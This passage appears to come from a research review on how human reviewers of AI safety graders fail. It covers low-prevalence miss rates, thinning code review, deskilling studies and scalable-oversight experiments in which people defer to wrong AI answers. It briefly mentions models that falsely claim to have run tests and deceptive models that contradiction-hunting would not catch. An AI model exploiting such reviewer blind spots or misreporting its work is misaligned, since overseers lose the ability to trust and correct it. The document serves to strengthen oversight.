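The reviewer in the top row misses nine out of ten errors without being tired, lazy or unskilled. They have the same sensitivity as the reviewer in the bottom row and make as few mistakes overall as they can. But if a wrong "no violation" is far worse than an unnecessary second look, their criterion is much too strict, and they are complacent by the definition used here. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards reduced the prevalence effect, which suggests that people can adjust when the stakes are clear.

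The criterion can also differ within one batch. In the invented example, 20 of the 60 flags are wrong, so the equal-cost criterion for flagged transcripts is 2. Ten of the 940 unflagged transcripts have wrong verdicts, so the criterion for those is 93. A reviewer who moves from the flagged transcripts to the unflagged ones therefore has reason to require much stronger evidence of an error, even though the unflagged transcripts are where the grader's misses are.

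Experiments mostly agree with the theory about what changes when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting a target became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Radiologists and airport screeners didn't differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

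A stricter criterion for reporting a target may not fully explain why people miss rare ones. It should also reduce false alarms, but *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people missed more targets when they were rare without raising fewer false alarms. Habit can also contribute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some circumstances people get so used to answering "absent" that they respond too quickly. Reviewers could develop the same habit if approving is the right decision 199 times out of 200.

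How much this applies to safety reviewers depends partly on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect nothing. Safety reviewers seldom learn whether a finding they approved was correct, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. But the feedback seems to work by teaching people how rare targets are, and reviewers may learn that from the grader's published accuracy instead.

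Without feedback, the drift can go the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items that varied along a continuous scale. As one category became rarer, people stretched it to include items they would earlier have left out. A reviewer who has seen only harmless transcripts for a month might similarly start calling mild exaggeration deception. This seems most plausible where the line between harmless and harmful is blurred, as it is for many traits that an AI grader scores. In more applied search tasks, such as spotting road hazards or cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the usual shift towards answering "absent" but didn't reliably reverse it.

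### Over months of use

Software companies have the best long-term records of people checking AI work. When a developer proposes a change to a program, called a pull request, a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

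By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
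| With human approval but no comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| With an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A careful reviewer may have nothing to add, so an approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code. But the pattern is what one would expect if reviewers had to spread a fixed amount of attention over more work.

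He and colleagues found no sign that reviewers gave AI-written code less scrutiny than other code, which counts against growing trust in AI as the main cause. They compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments, took about 20% longer from first human review to merging, and were no less likely to get a human review. The comparison is correlational, because the AI label may go with harder or easier changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a similar result from Zhong and colleagues, who found in 278,790 review conversations that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. It also cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review, and that people involved in the others are often steering the AI agent instead of independently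 reviewing its code. People may look closely at the AI work they review while a growing amount goes through unread.

The thinner review did no obvious harm. The share of the company's pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if many more defects had been getting through. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, authors were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is some evidence against the view that weaker human checking soon leads to worse results, though the automated reviewers may have found defects that people no longer caught.

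He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects, incidents and long-term maintenance problems. Safety review lacks even this rough warning signal. Broken code often fails where someone can see it and undo it, but a wrong "no violation" finding may have no visible effect until the model does something serious.

The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds signs that review has also weakened in open-source projects for AI research and development. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so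 a few very active people may account for most of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined.

These records show how much checking teams did, but they can't be used to separate the effects of trust from those of workload on any one reviewer. To find out whether reviewers grow complacent over a year, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers under a steady workload and measure how many known errors they catch.

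### What restores checking

A reviewer who sees the grader make a bad mistake will probably check more closely afterwards. The closest experimental evidence comes from search tasks in which researchers told people about their own misses. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues falsely told people that some of their correct "absent" answers had been misses. The participants became more willing to report a target and found more of the rare ones. In a mammography task, Kunar and colleagues exaggerated people's misses so much that the participants became too willing to report a cancer.

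A failure can only put people on their guard if they notice it, which may be why early errors by the AI didn't do so in the number-checking experiment by Beck and colleagues. Failures may also have less effect once people are used to them, as the steady but unreliable routine in the flight simulation suggests.

The effect can last for a while after the experience that produces it. Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and every answer got feedback. People remained more willing to report targets in the blocks that followed, where targets were rare and there was no feedback. This is evidence that the effect lasts through later parts of an experiment, but not enough to assume that it lasts for weeks. If errors appear once every five working days and a reviewer's extra alertness wears off after a day, the reviewer would be more alert than usual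 at most a fifth of the time, and less if they miss some of the errors.

A team could therefore place known errors in the queue so that reviewers see failures more often than the grader alone would produce them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) tests a version of this remedy for the low-prevalence effect, which it describes as stubborn. The team could also have reviewers grade some transcripts without the AI grader. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, intermittently returning control to the operator can prevent complacency.

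Neither remedy gives an overloaded reviewer more time. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. A safety team could keep a similar record for its transcripts, so that anyone relying on a sign-off could see how much the reviewers had read.

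## Deskilling and the ability to check without AI

A record of how much reviewers read can't show whether they could have found a violation without the grader. Some reviewers may have lost that ability through lack of practice. Others may never have learned it because they joined after the team began using graders. Still others may have the skill but not use it because the grader seems to have done the work already.

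Studies of deskilling often measure only whether people do worse without automation, not why. The reason matters because training would help a reviewer who never learned to search an unsorted batch, but would do little for one who knows how and doesn't bother.

### Why automation removes the practice it depends on

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job creates new problems for the person who does the rest. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate, including rare but crucial interventions. But the operator no longer practises the necessary skills in ordinary work, much of which is now tiring monitoring. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before.

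The invented batch of 1,000 transcripts shows how this could happen in safety review. Someone who reads the whole batch without a grader sees 50 violations, including the 10 that the grader misses. Someone who reads only the 60 flagged transcripts sees the 40 violations that the grader found. After ten such batches, the person reading flags has seen 400 violations but none that the grader missed, which are the ones the team most needs a human to catch. They have also seen only 200 harmless transcripts, all suspicious enough for the grader to flag, so they may have a poor idea of what ordinary behaviour looks like.

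This reasoning doesn't show how much skill people lose or how quickly. The most direct evidence on that comes from colonoscopy, and it is conflicting.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for polyps, including adenomas, which can develop into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the doctor looks. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

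Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

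The doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 colonoscopies) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain even if the comparison is fair. Only four doctors improved. But the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, and the doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after.

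The comparison may not be fair, because the patients changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room to take more people from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical summary for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks some confounding probably remains. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

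The colonoscopies with AI give another reason to doubt that deskilling explains the whole fall in detection. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7% on average. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of their 734 colonoscopies with AI, compared with 28.4% before they had it. That difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. If it was real, either the doctors' own detection had declined by more than AI improved it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Fewer adenomas would also explain part of the fall on days without AI.

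Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such fall in Norway. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors performed colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

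Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain between the first and last phases almost disappeared when the analysis adjusted for which doctors had performed the colonoscopies.

A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at one Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Their detection rates without AI did not decline over three years. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and was not randomised.

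| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all very experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | 53, excluding novices |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443 without AI | 5,013 across three phases | 4,712, half with AI |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm | An adenoma |
| When researchers measured unaided work | While doctors used AI on other days | After doctors had stopped using AI | While AI was in use in other rooms |
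| Length of study | 6 months | About 3.5 years | 3 years |
| Change in unaided detection | 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change | No decline |

The Norwegian trial is larger than the Polish study, and each doctor served as their own comparison, but it could still have missed a moderate loss of skill. By a rough calculation, the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The AI also gave the experienced doctors no measurable benefit. If they largely ignored it, using it was unlikely to weaken their own skills.

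The studies may disagree partly because they used different measures. A doctor who started to overlook very small adenomas would score lower on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one, which leaves out anything under 5 mm. The number of advanced adenomas in Poland stayed steady, which fits this explanation, but they were too rare to support a firm conclusion.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another possibility, that deskilling may be temporary and disappear after people stop using the AI. On this view, the Polish doctors still had their skill but used less of it while they were using AI for some of their work. Three months seems too short to lose an ability built up over 28 years. In comments carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk called the drop "a genuine change in behavior", and they suggest in their paper that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less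 focused without it. They cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected support from AI. Data on how long the Polish doctors spent inspecting each bowel would have helped to test this explanation, but the study had none.

The Japanese result counts against it, because those doctors also worked at a centre that used AI and their unaided detection held up. But the Japanese study covered three years, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a decline. The Polish study was too short for such improvement to matter much. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish finding as a signal, its term for evidence from a single study or a design open to confounding. That seems right. There is some evidence that experienced people do worse without AI during periods when they use it in the rest of their work, and little evidence that they permanently lose the skill.

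The Norwegian result is less reassuring for safety review than it first looks, because a safety team plans to keep its grader and needs to know what happens while it is in use. A reviewer who spends most of the week on flagged transcripts and Friday afternoon on unflagged ones is closer to the Polish doctor on a day without AI.

### Learning a skill with AI at hand

The colonoscopy studies mostly concern people who had learned the job before AI arrived. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested people learning something new. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used.

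The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (The paper also reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which would be about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code did.

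Shen and Tamkin attribute the gap in debugging to practice. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. This is close to Bainbridge's argument, except that the assistant stopped people from acquiring a skill in the first place.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six patterns:

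| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to debug or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
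| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The people who asked only about concepts did about as well as those without AI, and they still had to fix their own errors. Those who repeatedly asked the assistant to find or check for mistakes scored lowest, and their approach is close to what a reviewer does with an AI grader. But the groups were very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who were already struggling may have asked it to check their work more often. Anthropic warns that the analysis doesn't establish that any pattern of use caused better or worse learning.

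The randomised comparison between the two main groups is stronger evidence but also has limits. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would last or whether the AI group would catch up with more experience of the library. Participants were also told to work as fast as they could, which probably encouraged them to delegate.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was removed, and people asked more often when help cost them less. Here too, the people who asked may have been the ones who were struggling.

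It is hard to tell from someone's AI-assisted work whether they are learning. Yao (*When the Scaffold Stays On*, 2026) points out that a programmer who uses AI in place of practice can produce the same output as one who uses it to practise better. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, an online programming contest platform with no enforced limits on AI, and linked their records to in-person contests that prohibit it. The patterns were consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it as a substitute.

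The same difficulty affects evidence about whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data from AI products can show, at enormous scale, people using skills they already have, but can't easily show whether they are forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. The paper therefore does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

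### What a safety reviewer has to be able to do

None of these studies measured deskilling in people who evaluate AI models for safety, so the risk to them has to be inferred from what their work requires and which parts of it AI now does.

To read a long transcript, a reviewer has to keep track of what the model was asked to do and what information it had at each step, and notice when its account of its work doesn't match its tool calls. If the grader provides a summary and quotes the suspicious lines, the reviewer can reach a verdict without reading the rest. In the Trio experiment, the gap between the two groups was smallest on code reading, which Shen and Tamkin expected because both groups had probably read similar amounts of code. Reviewers may likewise keep most of their reading skill if they still read whole transcripts, but perhaps not if they go straight to the quoted lines.

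Reviewers also have to know how evaluations break. In the runs that Gray Swan mislabelled, a change in a default setting had left the models' extended reasoning on. A reviewer could have read every transcript carefully and still approved the wrong label. To suspect the error, they would have needed to know that defaults change and that this one affected the result. People probably learn such things mainly by running evaluations and working out why they failed. If an auditing agent sets up the runs and repairs its own failures, a new reviewer doesn't get that experience. Of the skills reviewers need, this one looks most at risk because it is the most like debugging.

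Forming hypotheses about a model is a less visible skill. If a model reports that it ran a set of tests when it hadn't, a good reviewer may wonder whether it does this only when the tests are slow, and then look for other transcripts with slow tests, including ones that the grader passed. A queue of flags gives the reviewer no reason to do this, because it already determines which transcripts to read. The developers who started from ChatGPT's code reviews mostly looked at the places ChatGPT had flagged. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, scenario writers get some practice at imagining how a model might misbehave, but the investigator model does the follow-up.

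Experience offers only limited protection, because what a reviewer knows about models goes out of date. A reviewer who learned in 2024 how models misled users has to learn again when a new model misleads them differently. In this respect, even a veteran reviewer is more like a programmer using an unfamiliar library than a doctor who has performed colonoscopies for 28 years. More than half of the participants in the Trio experiment had at least seven years' coding experience, and the AI group scored lower at every level of experience, although the subgroups were small.

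### Which skills are still worth keeping

People stop using many skills when a machine takes over a task, and often they are right to. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because anyone can fix a syntax error by searching the web or asking an AI. A safety reviewer also has little need to total scores by hand or sort 1,000 transcripts as fast as an automated grader. On this view, getting worse at a task without the machine is a problem only if people will have to do it without the machine.

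In *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues (2025) reject the obvious response to deskilling, which is for doctors to leave the AI on all the time. They argue that the system is supposed to support doctors' skills, not replace them. This argument isn't very strong by itself, because if patients did best with the AI always on, losing unaided skill would matter mainly when the system failed or wasn't available.

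The argument is stronger for a safety reviewer, whose job is to find mistakes the grader makes while it appears to be working normally. The reviewer therefore needs the skills to check the grader's work unaided every working day, not just when the software is down.

Reviewers still need the skills to discover that the grader was wrong. They must be able to judge a transcript without a verdict, search a batch with no flags, and work out whether a test measured what it is labeled as measuring. When an auditing agent reports that it found nothing, they need to know the model and the test well enough to name something the agent should have tried but didn't.

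A team might reasonably use another AI system to help with each of these tasks, but it would then need someone with the skill to judge whether that system is right. If nobody on the team can do that, the team is relying on agreement between AI systems and should say so in its sign-off.

The reviewer doesn't have to be better than the grader at any of this. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who was right 90% of the time caught 27 of the grader's 30 errors in 124 disagreements, so about one disagreement in five identified an error. If the same reviewer's accuracy fell to 70%, they would disagree on about 312 transcripts and catch 21 errors, or one for every 15 disagreements. The team would have two and a half times as many disagreements to resolve, and might well decide that this reviewer's objections weren't worth the time, even though they would still include most of the grader's errors.

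The team would learn little about such a decline from ordinary sign-offs, because a reviewer who has come to agree with the grader on everything will still be right about nearly every transcript. The team would have to watch the reviewer work without the grader, for instance in periodic sessions with AI off, which Spadaccini and colleagues propose for doctors. It would also have to make sure that the reviewer didn't use AI anyway. In the first pilot for the Trio experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings.

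## Experiments on people judging AI claims they cannot easily verify

Even a reviewer who has kept all their skills will meet claims they can't verify by reading. For instance, an auditing agent might report that a piece of code can't leak data, and the reviewer might not know the programming language well enough to check. The reviewer then has to decide whether to trust a system that is usually right and is better able to answer the question than they are.

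Scalable oversight is the study of methods meant to let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. In the simplest arrangement, called consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Another method gives the judge an AI critic that points out flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that such critics have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but also invent problems.

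In many consultancy experiments, the model is assigned an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges are less accurate in this setup than under debate. But a judge who knows how often the model is wrong has no reason to defer to it, whereas a safety reviewer has good reason to defer to a grader that is right on 97% of transcripts. Open consultancy experiments provide the closest evidence on safety review, because the model argues for the answer it would actually give and so is right as often as usual.

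### An early success, reanalysed

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard questions while chatting with an AI model. People using the model did better than either the model alone or people alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that tactics such as cross-examining the model had helped.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that on factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who ended up with the wrong one had sent 5.6. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the model explained people's success, one might have expected longer conversations to go better.

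Recchia and colleagues think that many people used a simpler strategy of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never detects an error. Suppose a person knows 30 answers out of 100, and the model is right 60% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. The person gets 30 right alone and 42 of the other 70 by trusting the model, for a total of 72. If the model also gets right all 30 answers the person knows, the strategy scores no higher than the model alone.

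The reanalysis can't prove that people did this. They may have talked longer about harder questions, which they were more likely to get wrong anyway. On a second task, which involved reading long stories, conversation length made no difference.

A safety reviewer can contribute in the same way, by knowing a fact that the grader doesn't, such as the changed default setting behind Gray Swan's mislabelled runs. Such knowledge is valuable, but only for judging the claims it bears on.

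### Questioning a model that is right three times out of four

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people's own knowledge would help little. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI model, a version of GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew only that it was usually right.

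Participants first answered alone, giving a probability for each answer, and were right 55% of the time. Then they questioned the model for as long as they liked, typically about seven minutes per question, and answered again. The researchers had told participants about the tactics that Bowman and colleagues thought useful, such as repeating a question in a new conversation to expose contradictions.

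With the model's help, people were right 71% of the time. This was much better than before, but significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answers. They were right on 72 of the 192 occasions when the model's answer had been wrong, so they must have been right on about 82% of the rest, missing about 100 answers that the model had got right.

Even the figure of 72 overstates how well people caught errors, because in 20 of these cases the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people found the right answer by getting the model to contradict itself, by piecing together what it told them, or both. Questioning the model therefore exposed its error about one time in five. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

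The same people judged each question with and without the model, so the experiment can show whether the model made their judgment worse. On average, it did when the model's original answer was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would typically have moved to about 69% confidence in the wrong answer. When the model's original answer was right, the same person would have moved to about 82% confidence in it, so people could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

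Half of the participants also read an argument by the model for each of the two answers before questioning it. They deferred less to the model. Starting from 50%, they would have reached about 74% confidence in its answer, compared with 83% for the others. They also did better on the questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Over all questions, they scored 73% and the others 69%, but the planned tests found no benefit from the arguments. They were also worse calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities matched the outcomes less well. This is probably because the model was right 75% of the time, so high confidence in its answers usually matched the outcome.

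This experiment gives some reason to think that showing reviewers a case for each verdict could help them catch more of the grader's errors. A safety team that worries more about missed violations than false alarms might find that worthwhile even with no gain in overall accuracy.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The participants in that experiment couldn't look anything up. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks, paid them $17.50 per question, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each answer online. The questions covered much the same subjects as before, but the answers now came from GPT-4, which had got 36 of the 48 right.

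For each question, people gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second estimate, researched the question and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. This is a little like an auditing agent reporting a finding and suggesting how the reviewer might verify it.

The suggestions didn't help. People who received them scored 73% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first of two waves of participants, those with the suggestions did significantly worse. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts later judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The suggestions also made people less willing to move towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but not when it was wrong.

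More worryingly, after reading GPT-4's answer and then researching the question, people in both groups were still more confident in the answer on average, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues show this rise in graphs but don't state its size. They attribute it to confirmation bias, because people seem to have become surer whenever they found support for any part of the answer. Participants in the second wave showed the same pattern even though they could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

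*Confirmation Bias* (2026), the peer-reviewed version, includes some participants' explanations. One participant, who had found nothing that disputed GPT-4's answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Safety reviewers do something similar when they search a transcript that the grader has passed, find nothing wrong and approve it.

Becoming more confident after a search finds no problem can be reasonable. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and research exposes 30% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no problem should then be 81% confident in the answer, even if it happens to be wrong. But people who do find a problem will lose all confidence, so average confidence across the wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%.

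In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers rose, so unlucky searches alone don't seem to explain it. But there may be explanations other than bias. People may have been too cautious just after reading GPT-4's answer because they didn't know how often it was right, and some of the later rise may have corrected for this. There were also only 12 wrong answers, and the sources a non-expert could find may have supported some of them.

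Research also helped somewhat. Averaged over all 48 questions, people roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct answer between reading GPT-4's answer and finishing their research. Some of this gain would have appeared even if they had just become surer of all of GPT-4's answers, since most were right. But they moved towards its answer less when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who did the research without any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, but their individual scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored below 60%. Most people who saw the answers scored close to 75%, which is what would happen if they usually followed GPT-4.

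The comparison is only suggestive, because this group had just ten people and they were not randomly assigned to it. If their mistakes had been unrelated to GPT-4's, they would have been right on about nine of the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. The real number was probably lower, because some questions are hard for everyone. But someone looking for GPT-4's errors might have learned more from these ten people than from the others, even though the average scores were the same.

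### What fact-checkers should see

In both of those experiments, people saw or heard the model's conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, tested what happens when people see only parts of an AI system's work. The participants checked whether sentences written by an AI model were true, a task that AI companies need people to do.

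The team took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. Specially trained raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the team treated the majority label as the truth. The team built an AI fact-checker that broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times per sentence. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

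The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while online workers who did their own research were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers therefore concentrated on these sentences. They divided workers into ten groups of about 72 people and showed each group something different.

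| What people saw from the AI fact-checker | Right on all 280 sentences | Right when the AI's verdict was right | Right when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes and reasoning, without verdicts (two groups) | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
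| Overall verdict only | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Overall verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | Worse (roughly 45%) |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

"No clear change" means the difference from the group that saw nothing wasn't statistically significant. The 45% figure is a rough calculation from the other numbers in its row.

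Jain and colleagues count people as relying too much on the AI only if they do worse than unaided people on the sentences it got wrong, which meets the strict test for automation bias. Scores on those sentences fell from about 61% to about 45% among people who saw the quotes, reasoning and verdicts. The group that saw only search results and the same kind of quotes scored 64%, so the harm seems to have come from the AI's interpretation of the evidence. As in Skitka's simulated cockpit, having the right information on the same screen didn't prevent the errors.

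Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotes worked well because people had to draw their own conclusions from them. The quotes may also have been more reliable than the rest of the output. The system checked that each quote came word for word from a web page, so a quote could be true and useful even when the AI's reasoning and verdict based on it were wrong.

The instructions had warned people several times that the AI could be wrong or misleading. In a separate test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to anyone who got at least 80% right, but people with the full reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on the sentences the AI got wrong. Every kind of AI help also made people slower than working alone, so they weren't simply saving time. They may have spent the extra minutes reading the AI's text instead of checking it.

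Some of the distinctions in the table are less firm than they look. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, there was no statistically significant fall with the verdict alone or with either version that gave reasoning and no verdict. But in one of these three groups the estimated fall was almost as large as the significant one for verdict plus confidence, so the results don't show that a bare verdict is harmless. The evidence for an overall gain from quotes is also only moderately strong, because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with none and only quotes showed a significant gain.

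The two opposed outputs had a weaker effect than the two arguments in Recchia's first experiment. The opposed outputs seem to have stopped people from relying too much on the AI, but did not make them more accurate. Jain and colleagues point out that this group had twice as much text to read as any other and may have ignored it. Recchia's participants could also question the model about its arguments afterwards.

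The benefit of the quotes disappeared with practice. By a later round, many of the workers had done more fact-checking. Their unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen to 74.1%, and search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference. Those who saw the AI's full output and confidence scored 70.0%, significantly worse than those who worked alone. This may be the study's most relevant result for skilled safety reviewers, because it suggests that people who are already good at the task have less to gain from an AI system's work and can still lose accuracy by seeing its conclusions.

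### Sending people the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues also tested a way to divide the work. The AI fact-checker judged the sentences it was confident about, and several people judged each of the other 280 by majority vote.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Total errors | Errors where the AI was confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 87.7% | 236 | 125 |
| The AI, with unaided people on the doubtful 280 | 89.3% | 205 | 125 |
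| The AI, with people who saw quotes on the doubtful 280 | 91.3% | 167 | 125 |

The error counts are calculated from the percentages and are approximate. Both ways of dividing the work did better than the AI alone, which is unusual. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, summarised by Recchia and colleagues, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But when people alone did better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. Sending people the doubtful cases works because they do better than the AI on those cases.

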